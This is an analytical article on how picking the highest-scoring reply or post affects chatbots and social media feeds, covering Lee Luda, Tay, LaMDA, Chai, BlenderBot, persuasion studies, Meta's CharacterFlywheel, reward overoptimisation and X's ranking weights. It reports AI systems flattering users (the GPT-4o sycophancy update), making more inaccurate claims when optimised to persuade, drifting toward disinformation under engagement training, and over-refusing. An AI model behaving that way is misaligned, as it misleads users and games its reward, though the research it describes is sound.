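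The score may also have contributed. According to Yoon, the 2020 version retrieved a shortlist of replies by meaning, then ranked them with a second model. Scatter Lab had tuned that model on human judgements of whether a reply was sensible and specific. A hateful answer to a question about a minority can be both, so those two criteria would not have lowered its rank.

The case is strong evidence that the pool of replies was bad, but weak evidence about the effect of always picking the highest-scoring reply. Testing that effect would require replaying the same conversations and comparing the top match with a random draw from, say, the hundred best matches. The regulator's findings don't settle the question because it was investigating privacy. Neither do the published conversations, because users post the replies that shock them. Some users had also set out to provoke the chatbot, and message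 boards carried instructions for doing so.

Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that Scatter Lab had decided to discard Iruda's database and model. Iruda's successor, Luda 2.0, writes its own replies. Yoon considers such systems harder to control than retrieval chatbots, whose developers can delete a bad reply for good.

### Tay

Tay is a shaky comparison for Lee Luda, though people often mention the two chatbots together. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and shut it down within 16 hours because it was posting racist messages. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes a Microsoft spokesperson who blamed a coordinated effort by users "to abuse Tay's commenting skills". The article also reports that Tay began by parroting others and later produced offensive messages of its own.

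When a chatbot repeats what a user has just typed, there is only one candidate reply, so choosing the highest-scoring reply and choosing one at random give the same result. The messages Tay composed itself might be more informative, but Microsoft's statement doesn't explain how Tay scored or chose them. Tay is therefore a good example of users putting extreme content into a system, but it isn't evidence for or against the claim that selecting the highest-scoring output amplifies such content. Kim Jong-yoon rejected the comparison between Tay and Lee Luda, saying that Luda didn't immediately learn from its conversations with users.

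### Meena and LaMDA

Google's chatbots Meena (2020) and LaMDA (2022) combined the two approaches. They generated several candidate replies and ranked them, which is a form of best-of-N. Meena kept the candidate with the highest probability under its own language model, so its score had the same bias towards common replies as early Smart Reply.

Google's researchers rated Meena's replies for sensibleness and specificity and averaged the two scores. *LaMDA* (2022) explains that sensibleness alone is not enough, because a program that replies "I don't know" to every question and "Ok" to everything else scores 70% on sensibleness, higher than some large models. If raters found none of its replies specific, its average would be 35%.

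LaMDA's quality measure adds a third rating, interestingness, based on crowdworkers' labels of each reply as interesting or not. This brings the score closer to the predicted engagement that some other chatbots rank by. It can also raise the score of an insult, since an insult can be interesting. *LaMDA* warns that a model can score highly on quality and still be unsafe, so LaMDA removes candidates with low predicted safety before it ranks the rest. The table gives invented ratings for three of the replies about closing the city centre to cars.

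| Reply | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Average quality | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It depends on the city." | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| "Try it on Sundays first." | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| "Only idiots drive into town." | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The insult ranks first on quality alone. It would still rank first, by 0.81 to 0.80, if safety were a fourth rating in the average, because its other ratings make up for its low safety rating. A filter that requires a safety rating of at least 0.8 removes it, and the suggestion about Sundays then ranks first. The radical but polite "Outlaw private cars everywhere" would probably pass, since this kind of filter isn't designed to keep replies near the political centre.

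Filters also miss some bad drafts, and choosing the highest-scoring draft can make users see those more often. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's drafts are insults, the filter misses one insult in ten, and the ranking puts any remaining insult first. With 16 drafts per reply, users would see an insult in 1.6% of replies, compared with 14.9% without the filter. If the chatbot instead picked at random from the drafts that passed the filter, users would see an insult in 0.1% of replies.

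## What happens when a chatbot picks the most engaging reply?

LaMDA's developers paid people to judge whether its replies were interesting. Chai, a chat app with millions of daily users, based its scores on what users did after each reply. Picking the highest-scoring replies made conversations longer and brought more people back, but Chai didn't measure whether the replies also became more extreme. A later study at Meta and New York University measured this and found that the result depended on which reaction the score predicted.

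### How Chai scored replies

Chai's chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe a system built on GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. They used a version with extra training on novels, because training on ordinary conversations had made the replies bland.

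To train a reward model, the researchers needed to know which replies users found engaging. Asking people would have been slow and expensive, so they mostly inferred it from behaviour. Under the continuation label, a reply counted as good if the user sent at least K more messages, with K set at 1 or 2 in most tests. Under the retry label, a reply counted as bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one. Some users also rated replies from one to four stars. Chai Research, the company behind the app, reported on its blog that users retried about 20% of replies and rated about 1%.

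The continuation label is a crude measure of engagement. If a user leaves to catch a bus, the last reply gets a bad label even if it was interesting, and a reply that says good night will nearly always get one, however pleasant the conversation was.

The reward model was usually a small version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. It used the latest part of the conversation to estimate the probability that a candidate reply would get the good label. For each message, the chatbot sampled four replies and sent the one with the highest estimate. Users in a comparison group got a single sampled reply from the same chatbot. The experiment therefore directly tests how choosing the highest-scoring reply, rather than a random one, affects engagement.

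### Conversation length and retention

Irvine and colleagues ran A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. With a reward model trained on 12 million examples of the continuation label, conversations were 51% longer than with no reward model. Going from 4 candidates to 8 lengthened them by a further 6.9%, and going from 4 to 16 by 13.6%. The second increase in length is 1.97 times the first. This is close to the ratio of 1.87 between the corresponding increases in selection pressure if scores are normally distributed. The largest increase in conversation length in any test was about 70%.

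Chai kept using four candidates because doubling the number doubles the computation required, and extra candidates can slow the chatbot down. When the researchers added a one-second delay, conversations became 3.0% shorter.

A separate 30-day test measured retention, the share of new users still using the app on day 30. The table shows changes relative to using no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
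|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30% gain would raise a retention rate from 10% to 13%. The model that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%, not 70%. The score that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, so some replies evidently keep a person typing without making them want to come back.

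### Avoiding bad replies

Irvine and colleagues also trained three reward models on star ratings. Users had given four stars to 84.3% of the replies they rated, and one or two stars to only 4.7%. Selecting replies with the model that predicted at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and using the model that predicted at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Using the model that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, within the margin of error of about 2.5 points. Avoiding badly rated replies therefore lengthened conversations more than seeking top-rated ones.

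If a score only identifies bad replies, best-of-N acts as a filter. Suppose the score always recognises the worst 4.7% of replies and rates all the others equally. With four candidates, a user would get a bad reply only when all four were bad, about once in 200,000 messages. Otherwise the chatbot would choose at random among the acceptable candidates, so jokes, compliments and political opinions would appear about as often as before. Real reward models give graded scores, so some acceptable replies would still be more likely to be chosen than others.

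Chai's tests show that selecting replies by an engagement score strongly affects how people use a chatbot. But none of the tests measured toxicity, flattery or political content, so they can't show what kind of reply caused the change.

### A test for provocative replies

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, did measure the content of the selected replies. They used 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a public chatbot that Meta ran in 2022 and 2023, to train several reward models. One predicted whether the user would reply, the same as Chai's continuation label with K = 1. Others predicted whether the user's reply would be long or happy. For each conversation, the researchers sampled 20 candidates from a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot and kept the highest-scoring one.

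GPT-3.5 then judged 200 replies for each score. It agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time on questions of this kind. For the last column, human raters compared each reply with BlenderBot's usual one. The column shows the percentage of comparisons the new reply won, minus the percentage it lost.

| Score used to pick the reply | Controversial | Unfriendly | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
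| None (BlenderBot's usual reply) | 17.0% | 9.0% | – |
| Probability of the reply | 16.0% | 7.0% | +3.0 |
| User replies | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1.0 |
| User replies with at least 20 words | 17.0% | 12.5% | +12.0 |
| User replies happily, with at least 5 words | 8.5% | 6.0% | +9.5 |

When a chatbot chose the reply most likely to get any answer from the user, it gave controversial replies more often. Pang and colleagues suggest that such replies may provoke the user into answering once more. Choosing the reply most likely to get a happy answer halved the rate of controversial replies.

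With only 200 replies per row, the rise from 17.0% to 24.5% isn't conclusive, because a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. But the gap between 24.5% and 8.5% is far too big to be chance, and those two rows differ only in the score, with the same chatbot, number of candidates and selection rule. This is the best available evidence that an engagement score can make a chatbot either more or less provocative.

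The effect was also much weaker than it could have been. If 17% of candidates are controversial, a set of 20 will include at least one 98% of the time, so a score that always preferred controversy could have raised the share to 98%. Under the correlation formula, the actual rise corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14 between score and controversy. With four candidates, as at Chai, the same correlation would raise the share from 17% to about 21%. This estimate is rough because Chai's users came for role-play and may react differently.

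Raters' preferences were not closely tied to how provocative the replies were. They liked the replies chosen to get long answers best, although 12.5% of those replies were unfriendly. When Pang and colleagues left out replies that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, the raters' preference for the new replies became stronger. A filter might therefore remove much of the provocation without losing the improvement.

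### Picking the most persuasive reply

A score can also predict whether a reply will change someone's mind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with language models that tried to persuade them. For part of the study, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much people's opinions would shift. The chatbots then generated 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

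On two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, selecting the highest-scoring reply moved opinions by an extra 2.32 points on a 100-point scale. For the smaller model, the effect of a conversation rose from about 6 points to about 9. Selection also lowered the share of accurate factual claims by 2.22 percentage points and added 1.15 claims per conversation. Across all the experiments, an average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. Applied to that average, the two changes together would raise the number of inaccurate claims per conversation from about 0.9 to about 1.2, an increase of more than a third.

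The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 405B to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Conversations with more claims of any kind tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim. A plausible explanation is that replies packed with facts scored higher and were also more likely to contain errors. Selection can therefore amplify a trait that users don't respond to if it tends to occur with one they do respond to.

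Selection added only about 0.6 points on models that had already completed their developers' full training, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies were more alike, which left the reward model less to choose from. The narrowing that removes minority answers from tuned chatbots may therefore also weaken best-of-N.

The study also tried training on successful conversations instead of selecting replies. After training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, the open models were no more persuasive, but the accuracy of their claims rose by 4.89 points, possibly because they learned to imitate the stronger models that produced some of those conversations. Selecting replies lowered accuracy, so evidence about one method may not apply to the other.

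### Training on users' reactions

Best-of-N doesn't change the chatbot's underlying probabilities, so the old replies come back if the company switches the reward model off. With four candidates, a kind of reply that makes up 1% of the candidates can't exceed 3.9% of the output. Training does change the probabilities. Suppose that insults make up 1% of replies and score one point higher than everything else. Training that maximises the score minus 0.2 times the KL divergence from the original chatbot multiplies the odds of an insult by exp(1/0.2), or 148. Insults then make up 60% of replies, even if the chatbot generates only one reply at a time.

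OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case. ChatGPT began to agree with almost anything users told it and to praise poor ideas, a tendency known as sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later said that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened another reward signal that limited sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests before its release had seemed to like it. Training had made flattery part of the model's normal output, so it appeared without anyone selecting flattering replies from a pool.

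A/B tests also select for engaging replies, but they do so by comparing whole models. This is a weaker form of selection than choosing among replies because each test is used only to decide whether to release one update. It can still let through a trait that training has already produced.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied such side effects in simulation. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between two versions of each message, and El and Zou trained the models on the winning versions. In the variant shown below, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the results for several problems.

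| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist campaign messages | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Encouragement of harm in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

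Nine of the ten rates rose. Of these measures, populism is the closest to extreme political content. In one example, a candidate who had been a "defender of our Constitution" began to campaign against "the radical progressive left's assault" on it.

The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose share of false posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In about 1,000 posts, that means roughly 49 false posts instead of 17. This is a real change, but 95% of posts still contained no disinformation. Llama's false posts became less common, even though its posts also became more popular with the simulated audience. Some of the smaller changes, such as Qwen's three extra posts encouraging harm, could easily be noise. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, so part of the change may come from training itself, regardless of how the messages were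 chosen. Comparing them with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much.

People somewhat agreed with the simulated audience. In a test of Llama's sales pitches, they preferred the trained model's version 56.2% of the time.

### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Meta has used engagement as a training goal on a far larger scale. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model, based on Llama 3.1, that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They ran a seven-day test of each of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024, and seven improved on the version they replaced. The best results were an 8.8% rise in engagement breadth (how regularly people use the chatbot) and a 19.4% rise in depth (how much they use it when they do).

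Most of the selection happened during training. A reward model picked the best of several replies to real users' messages, and the next version learned from those replies. The main score came from paid annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. Predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up were secondary.

Between the first version and the last, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that sounded preachy fell from about 25% to under 18%. Unnecessary refusals of real users' requests fell from over 20% to under 5%. Nie and colleagues were trying to reduce preaching and refusals, so these changes don't show what engagement alone would favour. Some of the engagement gains came from a new ability to send pictures.

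Emoji use, a clearer example of an unintended effect, jumped in versions 11 and 12, and the team had to change its annotation guidelines and training data to reduce it. In a separate experiment, they removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could no longer raise the score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model was copying and exaggerating the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Training can therefore amplify a trait that doesn't raise the score. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a fixed pool would amplify such a trait only if it tended to occur alongside something that did raise the score.

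Nie and colleagues describe filters that reject unsafe messages and a safety review that each new version had to pass. The twelve traits they tracked across versions don't include toxicity or political extremity. The study is good evidence that a company can raise engagement while making replies more cheerful and less preachy, but it doesn't show whether the replies also became more provocative.

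### Too much optimisation

Pushing harder on a score eventually stops helping and can do damage. The classic experiments are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised replies against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' own scores kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, these curves fit the results:

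$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{training}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score, α is the initial benefit of optimising, and β measures how quickly the benefit wears off. Both constants differ between the two methods.

If we use invented constants for best-of-N, with α at 1 and β at 0.2, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$. That is a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 candidates. With four candidates the gain is 0.67, compared with 1.25 at the peak. So with these constants, a chatbot that picks from 4 or 16 replies is far from the point where the gain starts to fall. In the experiments, training needed a larger divergence than best-of-N to bring the same benefit or do the same damage, but its divergence isn't limited by a number of candidates.

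*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, so the problem remains even without a separate reward model. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, again followed the second curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. If the true quality of replies is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they prove that

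$$\text{gain in true quality} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $D$ is the divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons used for training, and $p$ is the share of replies that are relevant to a given message. The first part is the familiar limit on how far selection can move an average. The second arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ replies, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. In this model, the data say nothing about any other reply, so the most they can do is identify the best of those.

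In tests of the prediction with up to 8,192 candidates per message and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable quality rose in line with the square root of $\ln M$. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but the returns to extra data clearly diminish. Chai's results look similar, with each tenfold increase in data adding about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length.

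CharacterFlywheel provides a case with real users. The reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest figure for any version. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, engagement breadth hardly changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues have since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. This check is useful for protecting engagement, but provocative replies could pass it if they really did increase engagement.

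### Flattery, humour and length

The most direct evidence is for provocation, but it applies only to scores that count any reply from the user as a success. Scores that measure approval favour flattery. Nie and colleagues found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups learned to favour flattery. Under Chai's continuation label, the same "good night" would count as a failure because the user stops writing.

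It also matters whose approval the score predicts. Frank was a bot on the social network Tumblr that wrote about ten candidate posts at a time and chose among them mainly by predicted likes and reblogs. Its creator, the blogger nostalgebraist, recalls that this often made Frank very funny and didn't make it sycophantic; "if anything, it did the opposite". This is probably because Frank posted in public, where most likes come from onlookers, who have little reason to reward flattery aimed at someone else but can all enjoy a good joke.

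That is one person's impression, and Frank's randomly chosen posts may have been funny too, since it had learned to write from a large collection of Tumblr posts. The case does show that engagement can come from different people. A private chatbot can get it only from the person it is talking to, whereas a public bot, like a post in a feed, can also get it by entertaining others at that person's expense.

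The evidence on length is mixed. Pang and colleagues found that BlenderBot's usual replies averaged 19.7 words or word pieces, and those chosen to get any answer averaged 20.2, so longer replies don't explain the provocation. Nie and colleagues found that predicted thumbs-ups favoured long answers over short clarifying questions, because users tend to react once they have a complete answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller models rely more on length when they learn from preferences, and that correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimisation.

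Pang and colleagues also found a less worrying effect, which was that BlenderBot asked for information more often under every reaction score they tried. It did so in 32.5% of its usual replies, and in 41% to 60% of those chosen for a predicted reaction. Asking a question is an easy way to get an answer without insulting anyone. But simply choosing the most probable of the 20 candidates raised the share to 43%, so selecting for engagement accounts for only part of the increase.

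## How does a social media feed score and rank posts?

A feed ranks posts much as Chai's system ranked replies, by predicting what the user will do next. But a feed predicts many reactions to each post and adds the predictions together, so the company also has to decide how much weight to give a reply compared with a like or a complaint. X is the best-documented case because it published part of its code in 2023 and much more in 2026.

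### From candidate pool to feed

In 2023, Twitter (now X) selected about 1,500 candidates for each feed from hundreds of millions of tweets. It chose tweets from accounts the user followed mainly with a model that predicted how likely the user and the author were to interact. It chose other tweets largely based on what people with similar interests had engaged with. Engagement had already shaped the pool before the main ranking began, so comparing the top posts with the rest of the pool would miss the effect of that earlier selection.

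The main model then estimated the probability of ten reactions to each candidate. The current version, which X (2026) describes in its code repository, uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It bases its predictions on what the user has previously liked, replied to and shared, and it scores each post without looking at the other candidates. If $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight X gives that reaction, the score is

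$$S = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

X adjusts these scores, sorts the posts and takes the top K. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the August 2026 code, explains the adjustments. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%, with a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. Another step penalises posts that closely resemble other candidates. X then selects 50 posts and shows 35, keeping the rest in case a later check removes some.

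The feed can also make a small exception to ranking by predicted reactions by moving one little-seen post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to about 15th or 16th place. The code can choose this post partly at random, but that option is off by default. Almost every other place goes to a post with a high adjusted score, so the feed is still close to argmax selection.

### The published weights

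Twitter was the first major platform to publish such a formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The 2023 weights below come from a list compiled by the software company PostEverywhere. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports the August 2026 weights. A dash means the list gives no weight.

| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
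| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | – |
| Quote | – | 5 |
| Copying the link | – | 20 |
| Negative feedback other than a report | −74 | −31.2 to −58.8 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The negative feedback in the 2026 column consists of blocking the author (−31.2), pressing "not interested" (−43.2) and muting the author (−58.8).

Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will react, not the number of people who have already reacted, so some users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Antipov reports that the average predicted chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the predicted like adds 0.05 to the score and the predicted report subtracts 0.023.

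X has kept changing the weights. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's AI-assisted reading of the code from December 2026, gives 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying every weight by the same number would leave the ranking unchanged. "Not interested" weighed as much as 86 likes in August and 79 in December, so the penalty became slightly milder relative to likes, although Mick describes it as harsher.

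A post's reach depends on which posts it competes with and how people respond, as well as on the weights, so doubling its score could more than double its audience or barely change it.

### Two posts and two reply weights

Suppose a user's candidates include a photo of a park in blossom and a post that says "Only idiots drive into town." Many people like the photo but have little to say about it, while the insult is likely to start an argument. The probabilities are invented, and the scores leave out negative reactions for now.

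| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 30% | 3% | 1% | 0.315 | 0.230 |
| Insult | 5% | 1% | 3% | 0.440 | 0.185 |

At a reply weight of 13.5, the insult gets 0.405 points from replies and only 0.035 from everything else. The insult and the photo score equally at a reply weight of 7.25, and the insult ranks higher at any weight above that. Changing from the 2023 weight to the 2026 weight therefore moves the photo above the insult, even though the pool, the predictions and the selection rule stay the same.

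With these figures, the insult ranks above the photo if its reply probability is above 2.1% under the old weight, or above 3.9% under the new one, so the change in weight affects their order only between those two values. A more inflammatory post, with a 5% chance of a reply, would come first under both weights.

Negative reactions could still push that post down. At the 2026 weights it scores 0.285, 0.055 more than the photo. An extra 0.13% chance that the viewer presses "not interested" would cancel this lead. Whether the formula favours provocative posts therefore depends heavily on how well X predicts rare complaints. The penalties won't keep a post out of the feed if it makes people angry enough to reply but hardly anyone presses a button to complain.

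### Rewarding conversation

Facebook had adopted a similar score several years earlier. In January 2018, it announced that its feed would favour posts likely to lead to "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, expected people to spend less time on the site as a result but thought that time would be better spent.

*The Wall Street Journal* later obtained internal documents that gave the weights. Its 2021 article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead.* reported that a like was worth 1 point, a reshare without text 5 and a significant comment 30. Similarly, Twitter weighted a reply 27 times as much as a like in 2023. Under Facebook's weights, the photo in the example would score 0.75 and the insult 1.00 if every reply counted as a significant comment.

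The article also reports that Facebook's data scientists warned of unhealthy effects on politics and news, and that European political parties complained the new ranking rewarded negative posts. These warnings are consistent with the scoring arithmetic, but the 2018 change also favoured friends over public pages, so we can't tell from them how much the comment weight contributed.

In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, says that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor". Ragebait is content that provokes anger to attract attention. People replied to posts that angered them, and the system then showed them more posts of that kind.

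X's remedy was to give replies *more* weight on original posts by friends, meaning authors who follow the user and whom the user follows back. Bier called this a 15x boost and said it had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which makes it four times as high. If the photo came from a friend, its score would rise from 0.230 to 0.380, enough to outrank even the more inflammatory insult from a stranger. An equally inflammatory insult from a friend would score 1.035, so the boost also raises the scores of arguments between friends. Bier could see the internal data but reported only the size of the fall in ragebait.

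According to Mick, X has since started labeling posts written to attract replies, and the label is described as making the ranking ignore their predicted replies. The final switch for this isn't in the public code, so it isn't clear whether it is in use.

### Replies to low-credibility sources

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) found that halving the weight given to replies made a simulated feed slightly worse when it came to links to unreliable news sites. If rewarding replies were the main problem with engagement ranking, lowering their weight should have improved the feed in this respect too.

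The study used a collection of 40 million tweets about the 2024 US election and labelled tweets by the sites they linked to. A tweet counted as low-credibility if its labelled links all led to sites on Iffy+, a list of misinformation sources, and as high-credibility if they all led to selected mainstream outlets. Only 2.2% of tweets got either label.

High-credibility tweets drew more engagement overall, so Li and Gao compared tweets with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of a low-credibility tweet's replies, reposts and quotes, compared with 46.4% for a high-credibility tweet. Low-credibility tweets averaged 1.6 replies and 3.7 reposts, while high-credibility tweets averaged 2.1 replies and 3.2 reposts, with about the same number of likes. People seem to pass on links to unreliable sites more readily than they discuss them, so weighting replies heavily works against those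 links.

To test other scoring rules, Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranker on a smaller scale. Their neural network predicted likes, reposts, replies and quotes from 18 features, such as the author's account and the time of day. They then ran a simulation that gave each tweet views in proportion to its score, changing only the scoring rule.

Halving the reply weight raised the exposure of low-credibility tweets relative to high-credibility ones by 1.5 views per tweet, compared with about 101 views for a tweet with a median score. The August 2026 weights made no statistically clear difference. Li and Gao also tried 2,083 combinations of weights, and 74.3% of them helped low-credibility tweets. Counting only replies and quotes reduced their exposure, but only by 6.9% as much as the best alternative rule did. The reduction was probably small because replies already made up roughly four-fifths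 of a typical score under the 2023 weights, so there was little to gain from removing likes and reposts.

### A threshold instead of a sum

Li and Gao argue that the problem is adding the reactions together. In a weighted sum, more of one reaction makes up for less of another at a fixed rate. With the 2023 weights, a 27-percentage-point increase in like probability offsets a one-point drop in reply probability, however unlikely replies already are. They prove that any rule with fixed exchange rates ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum, so changing the weights can't remove this property.

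Their alternative scales down the score of a post that isn't expected to draw enough replies and quotes, which they treat as more thoughtful than likes and reposts:

$$S_{\text{gated}} = S \times \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left(-(S_{\text{slow}} - \theta)/c\right)}$$

Here $S_{\text{slow}}$ is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, $\theta$ is the threshold, and $c$ sets how sharply the penalty takes effect. A post keeps half its score at the threshold, nearly all of it far above the threshold, and very little far below.

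This rule reduced the exposure of low-credibility tweets relative to high-credibility ones by 37.8 views per tweet. Without using the credibility labels, it cut the score by more than half for 63.4% of low-credibility tweets and 47.3% of high-credibility ones. With a threshold of 2, the low-credibility share of views fell by 8.1% and the high-credibility share rose by 6.4%. These changes imply that the low-credibility share fell from about 44% of views to about 40%.

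On the real platform, a low-credibility tweet received on average only a third as many views as a high-credibility one. The rule widens this difference by removing an advantage that low-credibility tweets have compared with a system that requires replies. Li and Gao's description of the rule as narrowing an exposure gap could therefore give the wrong impression.

Li and Gao checked whether the rule worked only because high-credibility tweets attract more reactions of every kind. A version that required likes and reposts instead had a weaker effect and moved high-credibility tweets down. They also ran 46 variations of the simulation, changing, for example, the network or how the reactions were divided. Rules that require replies and quotes reduced the relative exposure of low-credibility tweets in all of them. But at least some of these checks used a related rule that multiplies the two kinds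 of reaction, and its effect in the main simulation was less than half that of the threshold rule.

The rule did not detect false claims. Among 400 tweets whose claims a language model had rated, the rule moved the misleading ones down slightly less than the others. Tweets with a Community Note, X's crowdsourced fact-checking, also depended less on likes and reposts than similar tweets without one. Adding a text classifier with a small weight moved misleading tweets further down while keeping most of the original effect, but Li and Gao present this only as a proof of concept.

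The simulation also differs from a real feed in ways that affect highest-score selection. It gives each tweet the same score for every user and leaves out negative reactions and a tweet author's engagement with replies, the signals with the largest weights in 2023. Views rise in proportion to the score, so low-ranked tweets still get some. The top tenth of tweets received 82.5% of views in the simulation, compared with 98.1% on the platform.

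That last difference matters because the threshold rule left the top 10% of tweets unchanged and mostly reordered the middle. A user who sees 35 of 1,500 candidates sees the top 2.3%, so the rule might hardly change the feed unless that user's pool contained few posts above the threshold. Li and Gao consider the unchanged top an advantage because it protects engagement, but it also limits what the rule could achieve under top-K ranking.

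The study is good evidence that a lower reply weight doesn't reduce every kind of harmful content. It doesn't contradict Bier, because an angry post is different from a link to an unreliable site. If the reply weight is 5 in the two-post example, setting the threshold to 0.1 and $c$ to 0.04 would reduce the photo's score from 0.230 to 0.051 and the insult's from 0.185 to 0.144, putting the insult first again. Treating replies as thoughtful is reasonable when people are discussing an article, but much less so when they are answering an insult.

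### Content close to the limit

Another approach is to score a post's content as well as the reactions to it. In a November 2018 note, *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, Zuckerberg wrote that engagement rises, on average, as content gets closer to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when people say afterwards that they didn't like it. Banning more content would not solve this, because engagement would rise towards the new limit in the same way.

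Zuckerberg proposed to show such posts to fewer people the closer they came to the limit, so that engagement would fall as they approached it. This requires a strong enough penalty. Let $x$ be 0 for an ordinary post and 1 for a post at the limit, and suppose that predicted engagement is $1 + 0.5x$. If the platform multiplies this by $1 - dx$, the adjusted score is

$$(1 + 0.5x)(1 - dx)$$

When $d$ is 0.2, a post at the limit scores 1.2 and ranks first, ahead of an ordinary post, which scores 1. When $d$ is 0.4, a post at the limit scores 0.9, and posts a quarter of the way to the limit score highest. Ordinary posts rank first only when $d$ is at least 0.5, because the score then falls all the way from ordinary posts to those at the limit.

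The platform also has to estimate $x$ for every post. If its classifier misclassifies a post at the limit as ordinary, that post keeps its full score of 1.5 and outranks every correctly classified post. Ranking by the highest score would therefore fill the top places with misclassified posts, much as it selects overestimates when scores are noisy.

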